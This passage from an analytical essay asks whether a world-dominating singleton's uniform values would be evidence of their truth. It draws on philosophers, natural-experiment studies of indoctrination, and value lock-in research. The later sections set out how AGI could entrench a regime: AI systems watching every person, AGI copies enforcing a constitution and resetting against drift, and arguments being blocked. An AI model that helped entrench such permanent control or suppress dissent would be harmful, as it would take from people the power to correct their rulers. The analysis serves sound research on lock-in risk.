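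It is much less clear that federal force produces the disapproval of polygamy that Forethought reports among most Mormons today. They grew up in a church that forbids polygamy, among neighbours who also disapprove of it. In 2020 Utah reduced polygamy between consenting adults from a felony to an infraction, roughly equivalent to a traffic offence, and the mainstream Church showed no sign of wanting to bring polygamy back. The history of 1890 is not a secret either. Mormon disapproval therefore seems to do fairly well on both of Williams's questions.

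But the Church has power here as well as the state. It expels members who take a second wife, so Mormons who reconsidered polygamy would still have something to lose. Some fundamentalist groups that broke away from the Church still practise polygamy, and most of their members grew up with that too. In both communities, people's views on polygamy largely follow what their religious leaders teach.

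A powerful institution also shaped Mormon belief before 1890. Early Mormons accepted polygamy because their prophet, Joseph Smith, said that God had commanded it. If such influence discredits Mormons' later rejection of polygamy, it also discredits their earlier acceptance of it, and we can't tell from either history whether polygamy is wrong.

### True beliefs that conquerors spread

A belief can be true even if a conqueror spread it by force, and false even if nobody did:

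| | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread by power** | A conqueror makes every village boil its drinking water to prevent disease. | A conqueror teaches every village that the king's touch cures disease. |
| **Spread without power** | Villagers see that families who boil their water fall ill less often, and copy them. | Villagers recommend a useless cough remedy to one another. |

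Moral beliefs can be classified the same way. Forethought mentions that many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership because of British pressure. If slavery is wrong, British power spread a true belief, or at least a practice consistent with one. A Brazilian planter who dismissed abolitionism because the Royal Navy backed it would have been reasoning badly.

We can test whether a belief's spread depended on its truth by asking whether it would have spread if it had been false. Suppose a conqueror orders villagers to boil their water because his physicians compare treatments and abandon those that fail. If boiling had been useless, the physicians would have found out and he would not have given the order. But if he gave the order only because his grandmother believed in boiling, the villagers' belief would be just as true, yet they would have received the same order even if boiling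 did nothing.

Williams uses a similar condition in his account of knowledge. Someone who looks at a die and sees a 6 knows that it shows a 6, partly because they would have believed it showed a 4 if it had. Williams says such beliefs "track the truth", a phrase he borrows from Robert Nozick. Power can spread beliefs that track the truth as well as beliefs that don't. The villagers' beliefs can track it if the physicians' beliefs do, even if the villagers understand no medicine and obey only out of fear.

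Congress would very likely have suppressed polygamy even if it had been harmless to everyone involved. When the Supreme Court upheld the ban on bigamy in 1879, it said that the northern and western nations of Europe had always found polygamy odious, and associated it with Asia and Africa. Many politicians also feared the Mormon Church's political power in Utah. Some reformers did object to how plural wives lived, and evidence that these women lived well might have changed the reformers' minds. On the whole, though, the success of the federal campaign is poor evidence that polygamy is wrong. The case against it has to rest on something else, such as its effects on wives and children.

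The question is harder to apply to the most basic moral beliefs. People can easily imagine that boiling water doesn't prevent disease, but they would struggle to imagine a world exactly like this one except that burning cats for fun is all right, just as they would struggle to imagine 7 and 5 making 13. A realist might say that burning cats could be harmless only if something else were different, for example if cats felt nothing, and that people would then not object to it. On this reading, the belief that burning cats is wrong tracks the truth very well.

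That defence is too easy, because a believer in any moral code can use it. A duellist who thinks that an insult demands blood can say that he would not have thought he had to fight if there had been no insult. His judgements vary with the facts that his code treats as important, but not with whether the code is any good.

For basic principles, it is probably better to ask whether the process that spread a principle could have spread its opposite just as easily. If a ministry of education could teach a generation that obedience is the highest virtue, or that defiance is, with equal success, then the generation's belief is no evidence for either principle. By contrast, changing the teacher's instructions can't make a careful calculation of 7 + 5 yield 13. Wiggins wanted something close to this from moral reasoning, but it is uncertain how many moral principles would pass the test.

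### Peirce and the method of authority

People who feel sure of their values seldom ask where those values came from. In his 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argues that doubt is an irritation, that people inquire to get rid of it, and that they stop once they have a settled belief. He compares four methods of settling belief by how well each can keep doubt away.

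In the method of tenacity, a person clings to a belief and avoids anything that might disturb it. This tends to fail because other people think differently, and it eventually occurs to the believer that their opinions may be as good as his own.

The method of authority settles beliefs across a whole community. An institution teaches its doctrines to the young, repeats them constantly and prevents anyone from teaching or defending the contrary. It may keep people ignorant of anything that could change their minds, and Peirce notes that massacres of dissenters have also been very effective. He thinks authority is far superior to private tenacity, credits it with some of history's most majestic achievements and expects that it will always govern most of humanity.

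Authority can't keep everyone from doubting. No institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will reason from the subjects it leaves alone to the ones it controls. They will also notice that people in other countries and other ages have held very different doctrines. They then realize that they believe what they do only because of where they happened to be born and who happened to teach them.

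People who reject authority may next try what Peirce calls the a priori method, and believe whatever seems agreeable to reason. He thinks this makes inquiry something like the development of taste, which is always more or less a matter of fashion. He prefers the method of science, in which people's beliefs are determined by something that human thinking cannot affect, and he thinks everyone who pursued it far enough would reach the same conclusion. Williams and Wiggins disagree about whether ethics has any such external check.

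Peirce had in mind a world of many nations and did not discuss a singleton. His argument suggests that authority could last much longer under a singleton with uniform values, because there would be no foreign countries whose customs might unsettle anyone. A singleton that tolerated many religions would still give its people other beliefs to compare with their own.

People could still compare their values with those of other ages, as long as they had honest accounts to read. A citizen might read an old law code and wonder why everyone had once approved of it, and novels might have a similar effect. The authorities would still be unable to supervise every opinion, so a citizen who had learned to weigh evidence on an unsupervised subject, such as beetles, might do the same with the official morality. But these are only opportunities for doubt, and Peirce's argument does not imply that they would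 be enough.

A singleton would have no foreigners to make its citizens doubt their values, but the citizens would still have reason to doubt them, because different teachers could have taught them quite different values, even if nobody alive held those values. A thousand years without moral dissent would therefore be weaker evidence for a singleton's values than for those of a country where people had long read foreign books and argued with foreign visitors.

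### Kojève and Strauss on the final state

We have assumed so far that a victorious world order could be mistaken about values. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born French philosopher, denied that anyone could judge the outcome of history by a standard outside history. He set out this view in his lectures on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, published in 1947 as *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*.

According to Kojève, human beings fight for recognition as well as for things. In the earliest struggles, those willing to risk their lives enslave those who prefer to survive. The masters are never satisfied, because they place little value on recognition from people they regard as mere slaves. The slaves transform the world by their work and eventually win recognition as equals. History ends in what Kojève calls the universal and homogeneous state. It is universal because it includes all of humanity,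 and homogeneous because it has abolished class distinctions and recognises every citizen equally. This state would be a singleton if it had a single decision-making agency at the top.

Kojève holds that success vindicates this state. A revolutionary commits crimes against the existing order, but success absolves him because it creates a new reality. Only the end of history can show who has really succeeded, since Rome's victories looked final for centuries and were not. Military victory is therefore not enough, and the final state must also leave nobody with a reason to overthrow it.

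Kojève held that an idea proves itself by changing the world and surviving there. He defended this standard in an exchange with Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher. Strauss's *On Tyranny* (1948) is a study of an ancient dialogue by Xenophon in which a poet advises a tyrant on how to rule better. Kojève replied in an essay, *Tyranny and Wisdom*, and Strauss answered him. Kojève argued that a philosopher who relies on his own certainty can't distinguish himself from a madman, who may feel just as certain. He thought a circle of like-minded friends doesn't help much, since they may only be confirming one another's prejudices.

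Strauss agreed that certainty isn't enough and that philosophical sects are dangerous, but he concluded instead that philosophers should remain more aware of the problems than certain of any solution. Winning a war doesn't make a solution less doubtful.

Strauss also questioned whether the final state would satisfy its citizens. Kojève had conceded that only its head would be fully satisfied. If everyone else were contented, Strauss thought, they might resemble Nietzsche's "last man", who is comfortable and no longer aspires to anything. Such people might leave the state unchallenged because they could no longer imagine wanting something better, so the lack of opposition would be weak evidence that the state was good.

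Strauss's most relevant objection for singletons is that a tyrant who ruled the whole world with modern technology could hunt down even the most modest attempts at independent thought. Under earlier tyrants, philosophers could flee abroad or go underground. A world tyrant would probably also claim to be a philosopher and say that he persecuted only false philosophies. His reign might then face no serious opposition, just as Kojève's final state is supposed to face none.

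The draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* raises a related objection to theories that identify morality with whatever people eventually converge on. If people can influence what they converge on, then choosing one action over another could make the chosen action right and the other wrong, whichever they chose. For example, either of two would-be world conquerors could be in the right if they won.

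Kojève could answer that Strauss's tyrant would not have ended history, because a terrorised population has not received recognition. That seems a fair reading of his theory. But then a visitor to an apparently final state could not tell from its victory or its quiet streets whether history was over. The visitor would have to find out whether its citizens were free to object and still chose not to, which is much the same question Williams asked about the Martians.

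## How a singleton could make values uniform

Rulers have often tried to make all their subjects hold the same values, and some have come close. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, mentions the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. English monarchs' efforts had less lasting success. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and punished people for missing Anglican services under the Act of Uniformity.

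A singleton wouldn't face all the obstacles that these rulers faced, and new technology might remove more of them. Values have changed throughout history, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't mean they always will. He compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that change can stop. Whether it would stop under a singleton depends on what has caused values to change so far and whether a singleton could prevent those causes.

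### Removing rivals and exits

Other countries have been one source of change. Bostrom lists several ways they limit the damage a bad state can do, none of which would apply to a bad singleton. They may overtake or invade the state, some of its people may emigrate to them, and those who stay may take a more flourishing society as a model for reform.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives examples. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, Soviet communists lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

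Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution that wanted to stay dominant would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. They argue that an institution with enough AGI would have the resources to do this. Even if it assigned one AI system to watch each person constantly, this would take only a small fraction of the economy, because there would probably be far more AI systems than people.

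None of this makes people agree. A Catholic who couldn't leave Elizabeth I's England was still a Catholic. But a singleton that wanted agreement could then try to change its people's values without outside influences opposing it.

### Rewarding conformity

A singleton could make values uniform by rewarding agreement. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another, spreads this way. In a strict version, followers trade only with each other. When one person in ten follows the code, someone who joins loses nine-tenths of his possible trading partners, but when nine in ten follow it, someone who stays out loses that share. Somewhere around the halfway point, joining becomes advantageous even for people who despise the code.

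These people now follow the code but may not believe in it. They will probably bring up their children by it, since the children will need to trade too, and the children may believe it. A government can speed this up with jobs, fines and university places. The process can work whether or not the code is a good one, as long as followers can recognise one another and outsiders lose by staying out.

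### What communism did to East Germans

Governments can also try to shape beliefs directly, through schools and the press. The effect is hard to measure because countries with different schools usually differ in many other ways. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event puts similar people under different regimes.

The division of Germany was such an event. The Allies drew the border in 1945 for reasons unrelated to the beliefs of the Germans on either side, and average incomes in the two parts had been almost identical before the war. East Germans then lived under communism until 1990, when the West German system replaced it. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 to see what difference living under communism had made. Respondents said who should be responsible for the financial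 security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care, and the researchers counted them as pro-state if they answered "only the state" or "mostly the state".

In 1997, even after forty-five years of dictatorship, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to be pro-state than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. The gap was much wider among people who had lived under communism for longer. It was between 3 and 11 points for those born after 1975, who had known communism only as children and young teenagers, and between 21 and 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. Some of the difference was self-interest, since the poorer eastern regions received large transfers from the rest of the country, and allowing for those transfers removed about a quarter of it.

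By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two-thirds of that came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones growing up. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this rate the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

That now looks too optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln's *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) added the survey's 2017 results and found that convergence had slowed sharply. People who answered in all three years showed no further significant convergence after 2002. At the new pace, opinions about the unemployed would converge by about 2025, but opinions about the sick, the old and people needing care would take between 98 and 208 years from 2017. West Germans had also become more pro-state over the two decades, so East Germans weren't simply returning to views West Germans had held all along.

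Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also studied people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under communism. Those with an East German parent were more likely to be pro-state, though the difference was statistically significant on only two of the five questions. Being born in the East made no clear difference by itself, so parents seem to have mattered more than neighbours or classmates.

Critics doubt that the division of Germany was a clean experiment. They have found that East and West already differed before it, and about three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If people who disliked state intervention were more likely to leave, those who remained would have been more pro-state even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap grew with the time people had spent under communism, and that individuals changed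 their views after it ended. This answers part of the objection, but individuals' views had largely stopped converging by 2002, and selective emigration would also leave a gap that doesn't close. Communism probably caused much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

If the East German regime had never fallen, its people would have had no West German system to adapt to. After a generation or two, parents would have been passing on much of what the schools taught, and the regime's influence might have kept growing. Still, on the simplest reading, a gap of about 15 points means that about 85 East Germans in 100 gave the answer they would have given if they had grown up in the West. The state was therefore far from making values uniform, even after controlling the schools, the press and its own television for four and a half decades.

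The regime also failed to make its people loyal. Yet even East Germans who said they had joined the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 were significantly more pro-state in 1997 than West Germans on four of the five questions. They had rejected their government but kept some of its ideas about what governments are for. A singleton's rulers might likewise be widely disliked and still have shaped people's values.

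However, the survey asked about policies, not about what people value for its own sake. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. Someone who believes that will want the state to do more for the unemployed, even if they care about the unemployed no more than others do. Some differences between East and West may also have little to do with communism. *How to explain the German East–West divide* reports that East Germans trust state institutions less and are less satisfied with how democracy works, and that researchers commonly attribute this to a feeling that East Germans have been systematically disadvantaged compared with West Germans.

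### China's new textbooks

A second natural experiment comes from China's deliberate attempt to change what students believed. Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of its provinces introduced new politics textbooks for students starting high school. According to government documents from the time, the aims included teaching students that the government respected the rule of law, that China had its own form of democracy, and that markets needed a strong state.

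Provinces switched in different years, so students who started high school a year apart in the same province sometimes studied entirely different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013, one to four years after they finished high school. Within each province that had switched, the researchers compared students who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones. They then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where both had used the same books. This removes lasting differences between provinces and any change that affected a whole year group nationwide.

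Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They were more likely to see China as democratic, more wary of democracy without limits, and more sceptical of free markets. The government had wanted each of these changes. The typical effect was between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student with the median opinion to between the 54th and 58th percentiles.

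Cantoni and colleagues also estimated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students who came to hold a view because of the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8 per cent. At that rate, if 50 students in 100 would have trusted the local government anyway, the new books would lead about 4 of the other 50 to trust it. The median rate is at least as high as most that other researchers have found for television and radio.

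The government didn't get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity changed little, and their support for protecting the environment moved slightly away from what the government intended, though the change wasn't statistically significant. Students were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but no more likely to have voted or joined a political organisation.

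Students gave a wide range of answers, and about 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at three or less out of five, which eases the worry that they were only giving the answers they thought were correct or safe. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors and other bodies outside the government, which suggests that students were not just becoming more agreeable. The sample is a bigger worry. Fewer than one in five students answered the survey, and Peking University's students are unusual. They are very good at learning what is in textbooks, which might exaggerate the effect, but they also have a reputation for liberal opinions, which might reduce it.

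The results probably understate what state schooling can do, because the researchers measured only the effect of revising an official curriculum. Both groups of students had grown up in schools run by the same government. They could also read other opinions on the internet, and they knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught. A singleton could start earlier, teach for longer and leave its students with far fewer other opinions to compare with its own.

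A singleton would still have to start again with every new generation. Suppose it could repeat a campaign as effective as the new textbooks on the same people, and each campaign persuaded 8 per cent of those who still disagreed. It would take nine campaigns to win over half of those who disagreed at the start, and probably more, since the people who are easiest to persuade would change their minds first. Schools and censorship can move a population some distance towards agreement, but neither study gives much reason to think that they could produce complete agreement by themselves.

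The Chinese study also bears on whether such agreement would reflect the truth. Students' opinions of markets fell when the new textbooks, which were less favorable to markets, replaced the old ones. Unless the case against markets had suddenly become stronger, this suggests that the students' opinions depended on the syllabus. But the failure to change students' views on the environment shows that a ministry can't teach every view equally well.

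### Rulers who don't die and subjects made to order

Mary I's policy ended because she died and her successor disagreed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A ruler who didn't age would avoid the problem. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first.

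MacAskill imagines a more thorough solution, in which Stalin in the 1950s had been able to copy his mind onto a computer or train an AGI that closely imitated his personality. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever if nobody outside interfered.

This seems doubtful for Stalin in particular. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of a human could come into conflict because each might pursue its own happiness. Every copy of Stalin would want to be the one who rules. Copying preserves values more reliably when the person copied cares about a cause than when he cares about himself.

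Rulers could instead design their subjects. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. He thinks the population of a future dictatorship would more likely love the regime, because someone had made them that way, than secretly hate it, as people often imagine. The rulers wouldn't need to spy on people who were certain never to rebel.

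Designing subjects to support the regime would defeat one of the best tests of whether an agreement depends on power, which is whether people who are free to object still choose not to. Designed subjects could have a free press, open borders and secret ballots, and would still support the regime. Williams's critical theory principle would discount their support because the regime's power had produced it, but a visitor could discover that only by learning how the subjects came to exist.

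Values could become uniform by design without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If so, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure that their children shared their values. Many people in 1700, for example, would gladly have guaranteed that their descendants accepted slavery.

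People may also be able to redesign themselves. In one of MacAskill's examples, a religious zealot makes himself permanently certain that his religion is true, whatever the evidence. A party loyalist might do something similar to prove her loyalty, and ordinary people might be pressured to make themselves incapable of holding views their neighbours found disgusting. Some of these changes would be self-sustaining, since someone who chooses to want to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting it, will not want to undo the choice. If people could prove that they had altered themselves, a moral code that rewards its followers could require real belief, and pretenders would lose their advantage.

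### An AGI that enforces a constitution

After lock-in, most of the long-run futures that were once likely become unlikely. A society can agree for a century without reaching that point, because it may still change its mind later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt others. Because this concerns only those with power, the rest of the population could go on disagreeing.

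Other writers define lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. MacAskill prefers to define it in terms of probability because a dictator might be able to change his society but never want to.

He describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
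3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey, so the method doesn't strictly require a singleton.

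Every step would work as well for a monstrous constitution as for a good one. The main question is whether the AGI's values would stay the same for thousands or millions of years.

A singleton could make values uniform partly through error correction. Suppose that each stored copy of the constitution has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake at a given point. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. The institution can then repair the faulty copy. It can protect calculations in the same way, by having several machines do each part of the work and using the most common result. This method relies on the mistakes being independent, so the copies have to be far apart. Otherwise, a single event such as a meteorite hitting a building could destroy them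 all.

Error correction doesn't protect against changes that come from thinking correctly. An AGI has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are mixed up with its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might change them. Suppose the constitution requires democracy, and a rich man makes a million copies of his mind and demands a million votes, which the founders never considered. An AGI that has spent centuries among copied minds may have absorbed opinions on this that the founders would have rejected.

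The proposed remedy is a reset, in which the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AGI, tells it only what it needs to know about the case, and asks for a ruling. Since the way someone presents a case can influence the ruling, the institution can start many fresh copies, give them the arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. It can also let copies that know less examine the reasoning of copies that know more, and warn the institution if those copies seem to have abandoned a principle.

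This would sometimes fail, because the copies might never agree, or everyone who heard a certain argument might begin to doubt the constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a sufficiently cautious institution could then avoid the subject by building simple systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from everyone else. It could also halt technological progress so that new dilemmas didn't arise, or ban philosophy, since even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody was allowed to think about it.

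Institutions that kept doing philosophy might all end up behaving alike, whatever values they started with. One possible reason is that moral realism is true and they would discover the same moral truths. They might also do so even if there were no moral truths. Some philosophers think an agent should cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe, because its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. Institutions that accepted this argument might all adopt much the same compromise while still wanting different things.

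If a singleton's guardians are allowed to follow arguments to their conclusions and their values survive, that is some evidence in favour of the values. If they block every argument that might change their minds, the survival of their values shows only that the blocking works. The guardians might rightly say that blocking protects them from persuasive but bad arguments, but someone would have to listen to an argument to find out whether it was bad.

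Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely if necessary. They acknowledge that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They also assume that people will learn how to give an AGI the goals they intend, which they described in 2023 as an unsolved problem. Lock-in would require solving only an easier version of that problem, since human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could take its time.

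### Starting small

Leaders could build all this gradually. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first expect to stay in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, those twenty periods add up to more than ten million years. If the risk also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. These results depend on the leaders being able to use each period of security to secure a longer one. Past rulers seldom managed this for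 long, because they grew old and their enemies learned too.

The same process could lock in values that nobody planned to make permanent. A government might begin by enforcing a few minimal moral rules and gradually add to them. MacAskill thinks its leaders would have a respectable reason to continue at each stage. A liberal who did not entrench liberalism would risk a later fascist takeover, and a fascist would have the same worry about liberals.

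### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that any power would manage to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, emphasised that AGI could be immortal. Hanson replies that immortality is not enough to keep values stable or to impose them everywhere. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely without any of them taking over the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working properly over time.

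These examples show that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. They are weaker evidence against the full set of methods in *AGI and Lock-in*. A firm can't regularly bring back its founders to check on its managers, and a nation can't vet its citizens' motives before they are born. Old software usually fails because the world around it has changed, as when a program can't work with a new printer. A singleton could slow such changes if it was willing to stagnate. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a singleton that wants to keep both its values and its ability to adapt. He also doubts that an AGI's values would form a separate part of its mind that could stay fixed while the rest learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't assume this separation, and they propose resets partly because it may not exist.

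Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close to producing a global takeover is "foom", in which a single AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers it unlikely. But a dominant power might also arise in other ways, for example if most of the world's major powers agreed to create one, or if one country turned a modest lead into a decisive one over several years. Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could make values converge much faster than competition would. He therefore seems to accept that a central power could make values stable, and disagrees mainly about how such a power is likely to arise.

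Hanson's last objection is that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable society. The outcome would depend on whether it is easier to attack or defend a settled region of space. If defence is easier, each side could keep its territory and its values. If attack is easier, a singleton that had given up technological progress to keep its values safe might be in serious danger. Hanson is right that such values might not last forever, but a billion years is several thousand times as long as our species has existed, and their eventual end would do little to help anyone who lived under bad values before then.

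### Whether a singleton would want uniformity

A singleton might be able to do all this but not want to, since Bostrom's definition does not require its people to agree. A government might even use the methods above to protect disagreement, with a constitution that permanently guaranteed free speech and left everything else open to voting.

Self-interest may also give future rulers less reason to want uniformity than past rulers had, even though AI would make complete uniformity possible. A king who depends on soldiers and tax collectors has to care what they believe, because they can desert him. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a regime whose essential work was done by loyal AI systems would have little or no reason to control the spread of ideas, since the rest of the population couldn't threaten it. The main exception would be if certain arguments could corrupt the AI systems.

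But some rulers want agreement for its own sake. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia and treated Buddhist monks as parasites. A ruler who believes that heretics go to hell may want to convert them even if they are harmless. Whether a singleton pressed its people to agree would therefore depend largely on who was in charge. If it was secure enough not to care what they thought, and had left them and their ancestors alone for a very long time, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to their rulers' actions.

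## Which values struggles for power favour

Even a ruler who leaves people's values alone inherits the values that survived earlier struggles for power. The founders of a singleton would have survived a very long competition. If power convergence is true, that competition would have favoured similar values whoever had won, so it matters which values help people win and whether any of them are good.

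### All work and no fun

Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that we can't rely on evolution to produce ever more worthwhile forms of life. People evolved a taste for jokes, music and friendship because these things helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least did little to hinder them. Under other conditions, evolution could eliminate these things.

One of his scenarios involves minds that run on computers and can replace parts of themselves. A mind might buy a module for faster arithmetic, then another for negotiation, and its competitors would have to do the same or go out of business. If conscious experience doesn't help with any of this work, the process could end in an enormously productive economy in which nobody is conscious.

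In his other scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, having displaced the hobbyists of *Existential Risks*. In Bostrom's account, hobbies survived natural selection partly because they advertise hidden qualities. A peacock has to be healthy to carry an enormous tail, and a person who tells good jokes is probably clever. But such displays are worthwhile only if there is no easier way to prove the same thing. If employers and suitors could inspect a mind directly, they would learn nothing new from years of violin practice, and the violinist would fall behind someone who had spent those years working.

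Bostrom again proposes taxing the minds that only work and subsidising the others until both kinds do equally well. He thinks only a singleton could sustain this policy, though Assadi's alternatives to a singleton might also work.

Competition has sometimes changed how people live without anyone choosing the result. Assadi gives the example of farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. But this example is about a way of life, and doesn't establish that competition can change what people value for its own sake.

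Many practices today also seem to be competitive disadvantages but survive anyway. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests two reasons why such practices might not last. First, most people now live far above subsistence and can afford some waste, but their descendants may not be able to if wealth eventually stops growing and population keeps rising. Second, technology now changes so fast that the practices best suited to it have little time to spread before it changes again. If technology stopped changing, they would have enough time.

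### The values in power when competition stops

A singleton could end this process but not undo its earlier effects. Assadi points out that competition can change what people value, and if they later get the chance to stop it and choose their future, they will choose with the values it has given them.

Suppose that people who have hobbies own 90 per cent of the world's wealth and people who only work own the other 10 per cent. The hobbyists' wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and the workers' by 5 per cent. Each group owns half after about 230 years, and the hobbyists' share falls to 10 per cent after about 460. If wealth brings influence, a singleton that forms at the start will probably protect hobbies, but one that forms four or five centuries later probably will not, because its founders will see no reason to tax themselves to pay for other people's hobbies.

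Bostrom's remedy therefore works only if the singleton forms while people who care about more than work still have enough power to shape it. The example also assumes that each group's values stay fixed and only its share of wealth changes. In practice, some hobbyists would notice they were falling behind and give up their hobbies, which would speed up the change.

Competition might continue after a singleton formed. Ministries would still compete for budgets and officials for promotion, and the officials who cared most about winning might rise. A singleton could try to suppress all this rivalry, but it might then decay, because people inside it would have little reason to do their work well.

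### Winning first and enjoying it later

A serious objection is that competition won't favour one set of final values over another if agents with any values at all can copy the winning strategy and enjoy the gains afterwards. For example, a couple who want to travel the world when they retire can save as hard as a miser, and for forty years nobody could tell from their bank statements whether the couple or the miser loved money for its own sake.

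Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, elaborated it in 2013. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle space at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also spread at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy people until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range, so the Locusts would not necessarily get almost everything.

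The Eudaimonians' better intentions would barely slow them down. A probe that could build copies of itself on arrival would need huge stores of information anyway, and an extra instruction about what to do at the end would add almost nothing. Shulman suggested that it might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had gone ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is much less than the differences that chance would produce. Over an unlimited distance, even that difference in speed would eventually decide the outcome, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach.

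This strategy takes a lot of patience, and following it for so long may change people's values. People who hoard money for forty years may come to value it for its own sake, and a country that spends a century preparing for war may come to admire soldiers more than it intended. Since it is easier to make a machine patient than a person, another version of the argument has people delegate the fighting and money-making to AI systems that reliably do what they want. Meanwhile, the people work out at their own pace how to use the proceeds, so their conclusions wouldn't depend on what it took to win.

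Even this separation could be incomplete, because people think better when they talk to one another, and anyone they talk to may be trying to manipulate them. A rival who couldn't defeat someone's AI systems could still try to change that person's mind about what the systems should be used for.

### The cost of trusting a successor

Delegation also depends on people being able to tell whether their agents and successors share their values. If checking takes a lot of effort, some values have an advantage after all, because the people who hold them don't need to check so carefully.

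One empire might found a colony only if it can be sure that the colonists will stay loyal and keep its religion. Another might found colonies wherever it can and be pleased if they flourish, even as independent countries with new religions. The second empire will probably found more. Some of its colonies will break away, as Britain's American colonies did, but those colonies still carried the English language and law across a continent. Similarly, a devout person who avoids books that might weaken her faith may miss useful knowledge.

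On this view, competition favours agents who want powerful successors and aren't particular about what those successors value. It doesn't favour complete indifference, because an agent whose successors have nothing in common with it has not really passed anything on. The most successful agents would fall between insisting on exact copies of their values and not caring at all, and their values would keep changing, which would give competition something to select from.

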